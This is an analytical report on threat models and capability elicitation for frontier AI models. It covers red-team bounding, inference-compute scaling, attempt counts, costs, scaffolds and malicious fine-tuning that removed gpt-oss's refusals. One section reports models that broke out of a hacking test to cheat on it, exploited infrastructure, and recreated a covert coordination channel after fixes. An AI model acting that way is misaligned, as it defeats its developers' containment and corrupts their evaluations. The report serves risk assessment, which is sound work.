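Developers can't recruit criminals for their tests, so staff or contractors play the attacker. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains when this is good enough. The tester has to be a "bounding adversary", someone at least as dangerous as the real attacker. If such a tester cannot get the model to do the harmful task, the attacker presumably can't either, but a less able tester's failure proves very little.

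Redwood's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors who attack the model to test it. They probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might use the model, and they are probably more skilled. They can also read the same published research as the terrorists, so they can adopt any better scaffold that outsiders release.

Redwood compares the testers' labour and skills with the attacker's. For reasoning models, the comparison must also include compute. Tests by a hundred skilled contractors with 50,000 tokens per attempt do not show the most that the criminal group in the table could achieve, because that group can afford 125 attempts of ten million tokens each. To be safe, the testers should match or exceed the attacker on every row of the table, because nobody knows how much extra skill would make up for having fewer attempts.

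If a team with a state's resources fails, a novice would very probably fail too, so one well-resourced test can rule out several types of actor at once. But if the team succeeds, the developer learns little about the novice and has to repeat the test with fewer resources to find out who else could succeed.

The argument fails for the strongest attackers, because no developer can build a red team as capable as a major intelligence service. It is also hard to make for weaker states. Zhang reports that Anthropic, after extensive evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, could not confidently rule out that it would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer can still argue that the model gives a state little uplift because the state already has most of what it needs, but a red team's failure is not evidence for that claim.

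### Capability that rises after the assessment

The bounding argument also depends on the model and the tools around it staying the same. Redwood Research proposes repeating the tests at intervals as the tools improve, which works as long as the weights stay secure on the developer's servers and the developer can still respond. A developer that publishes the weights loses this option and would need testers as skilled as everyone who will later work on the model. Redwood doubts that anyone can substitute for the whole machine-learning research community.

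Better scaffolds, further post-training, or distillation (training one model to reproduce another's outputs) may make a model more capable without a large new pre-training run. This is a problem for laws that use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's law sets one of 10²⁶. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds. If its user multiplied the inference compute by 10,000, it might perform like a model trained with 10²⁷.

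In an earlier version of *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) described this as "breaking" the strategy of governing AI through compute thresholds. By October 2025 he wrote only that it complicates the strategy. Models with more training compute benefit from inference compute too, so they are still likely to be the most capable, and he no longer thinks the problem necessarily means abandoning the thresholds.

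Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's concern against published benchmark results. Models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, although the token counts differ by a factor of about 14. Both figures are close to Ord's rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth 0.7 of an order of magnitude of training compute. By that rule, 10,000 times the inference compute is worth about 630 times the training compute, which is close to the thousandfold gain in Ord's example.

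So the two largely agree about the exchange rate but disagree about how far it holds. Ruiloba Portilla finds that scores level off in every period he examined, which would limit what a small model can do. Ord accepts that such plateaus exist, but expects developers to keep raising the number of tokens at which they occur. Ruiloba Portilla's data partly support Ord, since the number of tokens at which models reach their best score has generally grown. The data also come from single benchmark runs, so they don't show what happens when someone makes many attempts and keeps the best, as the criminal group would with its private copy of the server.

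Compute thresholds still seem a reasonable way to choose which models to examine first. But a model below the threshold may be harmful if used by someone with a large budget and a way to check the results. Ord suggests that regulators could rely more on capability tests that assume a large inference budget.

Distillation could also let models do with little computation what previously took a lot. Ord describes a cycle in which a developer lets a model work for a long time on many problems, trains a new model to give equally good answers without the extra work, and then repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. After 40 days, its Elo rating was 5,185 with a full search of possible moves, well above the best human players, and 3,055 without any search, roughly the level of a professional.

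If the same method worked for language models, an ability that only states can afford now might become available to novices in a later, cheaper model. Ord cautions that nobody has yet seen a developer use the method successfully for language models. Ruiloba Portilla considers this possibility harder to dismiss than the argument about thresholds, because cheap inference makes the necessary training data cheap. But public data don't show whether developers are running such a cycle.

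### When the model is the actor

A novice who uses a model as an adviser has to carry out each step himself, and he may misunderstand the instructions or overlook a mistake. A model that works for hours with tools can carry out the steps, check the results and correct its own errors. Cyberattacks happen entirely on computers, so the novice's lack of skill is much less of a barrier when he has such a model. In biology he still needs materials and a laboratory, so threat models for the two fields should treat the same improvement in a model differently.

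A model can also cause harm that nobody asked for. CSIS treats the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 as an early example, relying partly on OpenAI's preliminary account. While taking a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, gained greater privileges, moved between systems and took information that helped them cheat on the test. According to one timeline described by CSIS, weeks earlier models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits after staff accidentally gave them impossible tasks. OpenAI fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but the agents recreated their communication channel within days.

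The usual steps fit this case badly. The actor is the model, and its apparent goal is a good test score, a motive analysts would not look for in a criminal. Its resources are the tools, permissions and computing power that the developer gave it, and the main obstacle is the developer's own containment. Uplift has no obvious meaning here, because there is no separate attacker whose success testers could compare with and without the model. Testers have to measure what the model can do with those resources and under that containment. They also have to study its propensities, which matter less in misuse cases because the human supplies the intention.

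### Use inside the developer

The Frontier Model Forum argues that a person with few resources usually becomes a significant risk only once a model is widely available, so developers can assess that risk close to release. Other risks can arise earlier. A model might take unexpected actions during a test or deceive its testers, and a sophisticated adversary might steal the weights during training.

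Reasoning models make the period of internal use before release more important, because a developer can use its own chips to run a new model for longer than most customers could afford. Ord calculates that if each task needs 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks on the day the model is ready. This should make a new model's public effects more gradual and give everyone else some time to adapt. But if capacity is scarce, the developer may well reserve much of it for its own research.

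A developer can also use the inference compute to train better models, as in the distillation cycle. Ord warns that a company could then make its best models much more capable without anyone outside the company knowing. The computation would count towards the EU's threshold, but the duty of oversight applies only once the company places the model on the EU market. Ord recommends requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near term.

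For the months before release, the list of actors should include at least the model itself, an employee who misuses it and an intruder who steals it. The lone novice, a major focus of release tests, can be added later.

### Does more reasoning also protect models?

Inference compute can also help the defence. In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI reported experiments on o1-preview and o1-mini, two of the company's early reasoning models. The attacker controlled part of the prompt and, in one task, tried to make the model answer "42" to a maths problem, whatever the right answer was. As the models spent more compute on reasoning, the attacks succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks.

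The results were less encouraging for harmful requests. The attacker could often find a wording that did not clearly break the rules, and more reasoning did not reliably prevent this. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) later found the same pattern in smaller open models. Longer reasoning helped the models ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents, but it made little difference to how often they refused harmful requests. When Wu and colleagues counted harmful material in the reasoning itself, longer reasoning made the models less robust, because each extra step was another chance for such material to appear.

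This protection is valuable for a company whose agent reads untrusted web pages. It is much less effective against the actors in the table, who instruct the model directly as its users. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also read its reasoning.

### New numbers or new threat models?

A sceptic could reply that the old threat models need only new parameter values. Money and time horizon are already among Zhang's six attributes, which he derived from existing work on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. On this view, analysts should enter a larger token budget, allow for falling prices, and repeat the tests more often.

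This reply works well when the attackers are human. The steps in the hospital example can stay the same for a reasoning model, but the estimate of what $50,000 buys must be realistic. The old scheme can also handle much of the change after an assessment, provided the developer keeps control of the weights and repeats its tests.

The reply is much weaker when the model acts on its own inside the company. Assuming a different budget for the criminal group would not have helped analysts foresee the Hugging Face attack, because no criminal was involved and the models were trying to cheat on a test. To foresee it, analysts would have had to treat the model as a possible attacker and the test environment as a possible target before anyone had decided whether to release the model.

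## How much does the result depend on thinking time and number of attempts?

A threat model has to include an assumption about how much computation the attacker uses, whether the attacker is a criminal group or the model itself. On some tests, the token budget has little effect on scores, so evaluators can pick a convenient figure. On others, models solve problems at 50 million tokens that they never solve at 10 million. Much of the evidence comes from AISI, where McFadyen and colleagues recorded how scores rose as models used more tokens on the same tasks.

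### How the AISI study worked

The study covers twelve models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between April 2025 and April 2026. Six were tested on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), HealthBench (clinical questions) and Humanity's Last Exam. For two hacking tests, the researchers reused earlier AISI runs, in which ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag challenges and five attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

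The budget for one attempt ranged from five million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones. Earlier text was summarized so that long attempts could continue, a process known as context compaction. On the five main benchmarks, a model could submit up to 999 answers in a single attempt. After each answer, it was prompted to refine that answer or try something substantially different.

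The researchers ran each model on each task five times with feedback on whether each answer was correct, and five times with only a confirmation that the system had saved the answer. The hacking tests had five runs per task, all with feedback on whether the model had succeeded.

McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept these methods simple and used a single scaffold for the main benchmarks. Their scores are therefore lower bounds, which better tools or further training might raise.

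### Reading a success curve

For each successful attempt, the researchers recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first gave a correct answer. They then plotted a cumulative success curve, which shows the share of attempts that had succeeded within any given token budget. One run of ten million tokens therefore also gives results for every smaller budget, assuming the model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit.

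To judge whether a test stopped too early, they calculated how fast the curve was still rising at the largest budget, the cap:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Here y is the success rate, so the numerator is the gain from the last doubling of the budget. Dividing by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts that into the gain per tenfold increase in budget. If a model solves 57% of tasks at five million tokens and 60% at ten million, g is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 percentage points. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as having levelled off when g is below 1, so in this example the test clearly ended too early to show how high the score would go.

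This could change a decision. For example, a developer's automated test might have an indicative threshold of 70%, and a model might score 62% with g at 10. If the curve kept its slope, the model would reach the threshold with about 6.3 times as many tokens, which a determined attacker might well be able to afford.

However, g is unreliable when there are few attempts. Across the study's twelve FrontierMath problems, each model made 60 attempts with feedback and 60 without. One extra success in the last doubling adds about 5.5 to g, so a single lucky run can make a flat curve look steep. On the 71 hacking challenges, two late successes out of 355 attempts are enough to push g above 1.

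### What larger budgets added

The table compares the usual published budget for each main benchmark with the largest budget in the study. The gains are averages across models, in percentage points. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
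| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's budget rose by only 37%, and all six models were still improving when they reached the cap, so it may have more left to gain than it appears to. HealthBench scores hardly moved even though the budget rose more than 600-fold. McFadyen and colleagues can't say whether this is because the clinical questions depend mainly on what a model already knows, or because the scaffold or the grading hid an improvement.

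The margins for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are nearly as large as the gains, so the averages are poor predictors of any one model's gain. The FrontierMath problems also come from a public set, which may have been in the newer models' training data.

McFadyen and colleagues had to choose what counted as the "usual" budget. For the two software benchmarks, they took the top of a wide published range, which starts at about 0.9 million tokens for TerminalBench and 0.5 million for SWE-Bench Pro. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of the work, reports that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. An evaluator near the bottom of the range would therefore miss much more capability than the table suggests. Readers often can't tell which budget an evaluator used, since 42 of the 61 published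 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token limit.

More computation clearly helped with hacking. All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag challenges at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covers earlier tests with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from ten million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points, so later gains required more tokens. Going from one million to two million takes one million extra tokens, while an equal gain from 50 million to 100 million takes 50 million.

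The data for The Last Ones come from a 2026 paper on cyber ranges (practice networks for simulated attacks) by Folkerts and colleagues at AISI and Irregular. McFadyen and colleagues analysed these runs and found that three of the five models were still completing more steps as they approached 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, had levelled off, probably because it had reached the limit of its ability. Mythos Preview, the newest, had also levelled off, probably because it had already completed most of the attack.

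AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Evaluators who stopped at 10 million tokens would have seen no complete attack and might have concluded that no model was capable of one. But this is a single scenario with five runs per model, so it can't show how many tokens an attack on a different network would require.

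AISI offers an explanation for the steady rise. For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking challenges, it compared the fewest tokens any model had needed with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task needed thousands of tokens and an hour's work needed millions. If the trend continues, a week's work would need billions. By this explanation, each increase in the token budget lets models complete slightly longer tasks, and a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI cautions that individual tasks vary widely around the trend, and that it has checked only these two fields.

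*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) also gives theoretical support for the pattern. It models reasoning as a partly random path through a network of skills and derives that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, evaluators still have to measure where the increase slows.

### Why a fixed budget understates newer models more

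McFadyen and colleagues divided progress between model generations into reach, efficiency and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts. Efficiency is the number of tokens a model writes to solve a task within its reach. Reliability is how often it succeeds on such a task. They could measure all three on six benchmarks. Newer models had greater reach on all six and greater reliability on five, but used fewer tokens on only four.

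A small token budget misses part of newer models' progress, because they have mainly become able to solve harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens. On FrontierMath, for example, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. A small budget would capture most of the progress if newer models had mainly become more efficient instead.

AISI expresses the difference as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon on hacking tasks from about 40 minutes to about four hours. For the most capable models, it rose from roughly two hours to 14. AISI also estimated that, over the past year of releases, horizons grew about 60% faster at the larger budget than at the smaller one.

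The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved the longest tasks almost every time even with 2.5 million tokens, so it needs longer tasks to measure how much more they would achieve with a larger budget.

This creates a problem for developers who judge a new model by comparing it with an older one they consider safe. The two may score the same at 2.5 million tokens and very differently at 50 million. The choice of tasks matters too, because AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A developer who tests the models on only a few tasks could easily pick ones on which the new model does worse.

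### One long attempt or several short ones

Evaluators can use ten million tokens on one long attempt (serial scaling) or on ten attempts of one million each (parallel scaling). A long attempt lets the model build on its own work and correct mistakes, while separate attempts let it start over if its first idea was bad.

McFadyen and colleagues compared longer thinking with more attempts at the same total token budget, counting a task as solved if any attempt solved it. Splitting the largest budget across ten attempts raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. The gain was about six percentage points on TerminalBench and only three on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. In these three benchmarks, the model uses tools in an environment that keeps its earlier changes, and a short attempt may end before the model makes useful progress.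 Ten short attempts overtook one long attempt at about 219,000 total tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only above 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

The HealthBench gain is somewhat suspect because a small language model graded the answers, and its scores differed considerably from those of two stronger graders. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they fall equally in both directions. That holds for an average, but here a question counts as solved if any one of ten answers passes, so each question has ten chances to pass through a generous mark. The result on Humanity's Last Exam is much more reliable, since the same grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers.

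Newer models generally gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath some of them did worse. But Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Agents Slow Down* that a single long attempt can still be worse than splitting at 100 million tokens. They gave four AI agents fourteen open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster, where a solution's score can always improve. They rated each agent's best solution so far on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players.

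Independent attempts provide a baseline on the Elo scale. Suppose one team makes 100 attempts at a problem and another makes ten, all with the same agent. The first team will have the best of the 110 solutions ten times out of eleven, and odds of ten to one correspond to 400 Elo points. Making ten times as many attempts therefore adds 400 points on any problem. Agents working in one long session improved faster than this at first, but eventually more slowly. Once their improvement falls below this rate, starting another session is better than continuing the old one.

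For one agent on a shape-packing puzzle, the changeover came at 38 million tokens. Liu and colleagues predicted that splitting 100 million tokens into three sessions would work best, and it did beat the five other splits they tried. Three sessions led one long session by 264 points, which corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons, and led ten short sessions by 355 points. The researchers suggest that an agent commits to an approach early and has increasing difficulty abandoning it. Since the changeover point varied between tasks and they had no way to predict it, evaluators with a large budget should probably try more than one split.

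### When longer reasoning hurts

More reasoning can also make an answer worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested models on trivial questions, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, with irrelevant mathematics added. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. In the transcripts, models considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant mathematics.

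DeepSeek R1 fell further, from 70% to 30%, but that result is harder to interpret. The researchers took five answers to each question and sorted them by length, so the longest may be the ones where R1 was already having trouble. They did not see this drop when they asked R1 to reason for longer. They also had to design special questions to find a decline, and saw none on standard arithmetic tests. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

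The success curves in the AISI study could not have shown such a decline, because an attempt that has produced a correct answer counts as a success at every larger budget, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. A rising curve therefore shows that the model found the answer at some point, but not whether its user would end up with that answer.

### One success in many tries

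If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 5% per try, that chance is about 64% after 20 tries and over 99% after 100. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) uses this formula for a single problem and averages it over problems of different difficulty.

An ability that looks negligible in a single attempt can thus give nearly certain success to someone who can keep trying. The AISI definition of reach mostly excludes such abilities because it requires two successes. With five attempts, a model with a 5% success rate per attempt would have only about a 2% chance of meeting that requirement.

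Repeated tries are rarely independent, since the same model often repeats the same mistake. An average can also hide large differences between targets. Suppose a model breaks into 5 of 100 servers on the first try. If every server has a 5% chance of being broken into on each try, the model will have broken into about 64 of them after 20 tries at each. But if five servers have a flaw the model always finds, and the other 95 have none it can find, the total stays at five no matter how many times it tries.

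*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) argues that, in general, using average difficulty when difficulty varies overstates what repeated attempts will achieve. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for attempts with correlated outcomes.

On most benchmarks, the chance of success varies from task to task. If every task had a constant 5% chance of success per try, 14 more tries would about halve the remaining failures, no matter how many came before. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that failures fall more slowly, following a power law, when a benchmark includes enough tasks with a near-zero chance of success. For instance, if failures fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tries, halving them takes four times as many tries in total. Evaluators should therefore report the success rate for each task as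 well as the average.

Whether one success is enough depends on the harm. A thief looking for a working exploit needs only one success, while someone running an operation with many steps may need every step to work. Models can rank differently depending on whether they are scored on succeeding at least once or every time. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking work, gave each model eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one setting, Grok succeeded at least once on 80% of the tasks and Opus on 68%, but Opus succeeded all eight times on 24% of the tasks and Grok on 4%.

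A failed attempt may also prevent further attempts. Suppose each try has a 5% chance of success, and each failure has a 10% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out. The chance of success within 20 tries is about 33%, compared with 64% if failures go unnoticed, and more tries cannot raise it above about 34%. A threat model for an attack on a live network therefore needs an estimate of how often defenders notice failures.

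### Who can tell that an answer is right?

The formula also assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. The criminal group can do this with its private copy of the server, but a novice with 20 laboratory protocols may not know which one works.

McFadyen and colleagues found that telling the model whether its answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam. Allowing further submissions after the first added 25 percentage points with this feedback and nine without it. (They had removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by elimination.) On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 and 13 points. Feedback had no clear effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks, although on TerminalBench it let models make most of their gains within five submissions instead of 14.

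Without feedback, models also tended to stop searching. On every main benchmark except TerminalBench, more than 90% of these attempts were stopped automatically because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. Most of the token budget in those runs therefore went unused. A different prompt or scaffold might have kept the model searching.

Even the runs without feedback overstate how well some attackers would do, because the researchers counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct. Success rates fell on most benchmarks when the researchers counted only the first or only the last answer. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then switched to a worse one. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct answer kept it.

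The choice of feedback is an assumption about the attacker, so evaluators should take it from the threat model. If the attacker has a private copy of the file server, the model should get feedback on whether each exploit works. For the novice with a laboratory protocol, a fair test would give no feedback and grade only the answer he would use, probably the last one. A trained biologist could reject some bad protocols, so a test for that case might let a human expert discard answers before grading.

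The novice's disadvantage may not be permanent. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues had a language model choose the best of several answers. On some benchmarks, this recovered much of the performance lost when there was no reliable way to check answers. A novice could do the same with a second model, at least on questions where models judge answers well.

### What a long attempt costs

The price of an attempt depends heavily on how much of the input is cached. An agent sends most of its earlier text back to the model at every step, and providers usually charge less for text the model has just processed. In one set of sessions, Liu and colleagues found that about 97 million of 100 million tokens were cached.

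Claude Fable 5.2, the earlier example, costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. If cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, and the three million uncached tokens are two million read and one million written, an attempt of 100 million tokens costs about $78 for cached input, $16 for new input and $40 for output, or roughly $134 in total. Without the caching discount, it would cost about $832.

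AISI's figures are roughly similar. In its hacking tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. The average is probably low because many runs ended early. For The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues list a cost cap of about $80 per run.

These prices make the attackers in the file-server example considerably stronger. The $400 ceiling for a ten-million-token attempt assumes that the model writes every token, but with the mix above, the attempt costs about $13. The criminal group's $50,000 would pay for about 3,700 attempts instead of 125, and the novice's $200 would pay for 14. The novice would still need a scaffold and some way to recognise success. Because the same token count can cost such different amounts, evaluators should state budgets in dollars as well as tokens. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) likewise found that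 token use and cost have different relationships with accuracy.

Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of runs that cost $13 each, 20% of runs that cost $67, and 22% of runs that cost $134. The cost per success is $650, $335, and about $609, respectively. AISI recommends finding the run length with the lowest cost per success, because shorter runs rarely succeed and longer ones mostly extend attempts that have already gone wrong. This is a good way to estimate what a criminal with limited money would do, but it is less suitable for a state, which might pay $609 per success to reach targets that cheaper runs can't.

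Showing that a model can't do something is more expensive than showing that it can. The AISI hacking data can provide at most five straight failures on any one challenge, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a 5% success rate, evaluators need 59 straight failures, even if the attempts are independent. At $134 per attempt, that would cost about $7,900 for one challenge and about $560,000 for all 71.

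## What else raises a measured result, and when is the effort enough?

Tokens and attempts are the easiest part of elicitation to increase, since an evaluator with enough money only has to change a setting. The other methods require someone to write prompts, build software or train the model further. They also make it harder to know when to stop, because there is always another prompt to try.

| Method | What changes | Main cost | What it can reveal |
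|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and examples | The text the model receives | Hours of a person's time | Knowledge the model failed to use because it misread the task |
| Tools and scaffolds | The software around the model | Days or weeks of engineering | Whether the model can act, check the result and correct itself |
| Several agents | Copies of the model plan, act and review one another | Engineering, and more tokens per step | Success on tasks where a second look catches the mistake |
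| Helpful-only model | The habit of refusing | A short training run, with access to the weights | Answers that refusals would otherwise withhold |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The weights, by imitation of worked examples | Good examples, which may need an expert | Skills the model picks up quickly when shown |
| Reinforcement learning on the target skill | The weights, by trial and reward | Training infrastructure, and tasks a program can score | What a well-funded attacker could make of the model |
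| A skilled person | Who steers the work | Expert time | What the person and the model can do together |

### Measuring the gains in training compute

If a better prompt adds ten points on a maths test and a web browser adds ten points on a quiz, the scores don't show which improvement is larger. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed training compute as a common unit. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 50% without a calculator and 60% with one. If a model without the calculator would need training compute C′ to score 60%, the calculator's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

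In one of the review's examples, GPT-3.5 inside an elaborate scaffold outperformed GPT-4 with a simple prompt on a programming test. GPT-4 had taken an estimated ten times as much computation to train, so the scaffold's gain was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training computation. The scaffold also made each answer about 80 times as expensive to produce. Most of the techniques in the review had gains above fivefold, and many above twentyfold, while any fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

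Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their scores from other papers, so the individual figures are rough. They calculated a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting on maths problems, and they acknowledge that some of these estimates look implausibly high. The review also predates reasoning models. Telling a model to think step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, but a reasoning model already does this, so an evaluator can't get that gain again.

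METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave several versions of GPT-4 the same 195 tasks, which ranged from repairing a server to answering science questions (METR, 2024). In a simple scaffold, the raw model succeeded 5% of the time, and the version with OpenAI's further training succeeded 30% of the time. METR then added tools, better prompts and a second model that chose among eight possible actions at every step. Success rose to 38%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

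METR tentatively concluded that outsiders can't easily make a model much more capable once its developer has competently trained it to follow instructions and use tools. METR still expected substantial room for improvement, partly because it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service.

### When scaffolds help

Newer measurements differ on how much a scaffold matters. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web browsing and file reading. One scaffold was ReAct, a plain loop of actions and results. Another had the model write a full plan before acting, and the third split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's scores in its best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 percentage points. Starace found no general tendency for more capable models to depend less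 on their scaffold.

A software fault interrupted many of the Opus runs, and the 28-point difference falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The plain loop also had a web browser while the other two had a search tool, so the tool may explain part of the apparent effect of planning. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so it is unclear whether a reasoning model would have made its own plan anyway.

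METR found almost no difference between scaffolds on long software and research tasks. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested the commercial products that Anthropic and OpenAI build for programmers. For Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat the plain ReAct loop in 50.7% of statistical resamples, which is about chance. For GPT-5, Codex beat METR's more complex scaffold, Triframe, in only 14.5%. These results count against *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical post that argued METR understates current models because its own scaffold is almost certainly worse than Claude Code and Codex.

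The transcripts suggest some reasons. Programmers usually supervise Claude Code and Codex as they work, whereas METR's tasks run unattended. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was there to reply. Opus in Claude Code once completed its four-step plan, identified the solution as poor and submitted it anyway.

A scaffold can also lower a score. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), a model trained for use in a particular scaffold did worse with that scaffold than without it when given ten steps to write a missing piece of code. The model needed 75 steps in the scaffold to catch up.

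The results are easier to reconcile if a scaffold helps mainly by supplying something the model lacks for the task. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), in which strong models built scaffolds for weaker ones, found the largest benefit where the weaker model was making correctable errors. In METR's tests, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 already had a command line and a working loop, so the commercial products had little to add. But even a very capable model may lack something on an unfamiliar task. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum reasoning effort and found that developer-supplied procedures still changed its average score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. A procedure that improved that score had only small, mixed effects on command-line tasks.

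Prompts are the easiest thing to change, but the least dependable. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lin and colleagues added parts of a scaffold separately. Long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 points and tools raised it by 3.3, but the new system prompt (the standing instructions) lowered it by 2.3.

Using several agents helps some models and not others. Starace's system, which combines a planner, an actor and a rater, beat the plain loop on harder questions with Anthropic's models, but not with Google's or OpenAI's. In METR's preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better with Triframe, in which copies of the model propose and rate actions, while Opus 4.5 did better with the plain loop. Comparing two models in one scaffold may therefore favour one of them.

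### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Evaluators who can change a model's weights can use stronger methods, and so can anyone who downloads an open-weight model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a reasoning model with public weights, OpenAI's researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

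The researchers imagined an attacker who knows machine learning well, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect specialised data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This attacker would be a group far more capable than a lone novice but less capable than a state that could build its own model. To simulate the attacker, the researchers used the same reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models, and ran gpt-oss at its highest effort setting.

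The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without harming its general ability. They then trained it further in biology and in cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the remaining Tracked Category, because they judged that gpt-oss was far from High capability in that area and thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

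OpenAI compared the gpt-oss result with those of two kinds of model. o3, which the company had already judged to be below its High capability threshold, served as a check on absolute risk. Three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, showed what an attacker could already download, and so how much capability gpt-oss would add.

In biology, the training raised many scores, mostly because the model no longer refused and had learned to use a web browser better. On written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the retrained model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. On four other tests, run with the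 biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag hacking challenges and tested it on professional-level ones kept out of training. Its score rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model failed every time unless it received hints. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's successful solutions did not help, and having the model choose the best of several possible actions at each step helped very little. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set, which is probably too many to go unnoticed on a live network.

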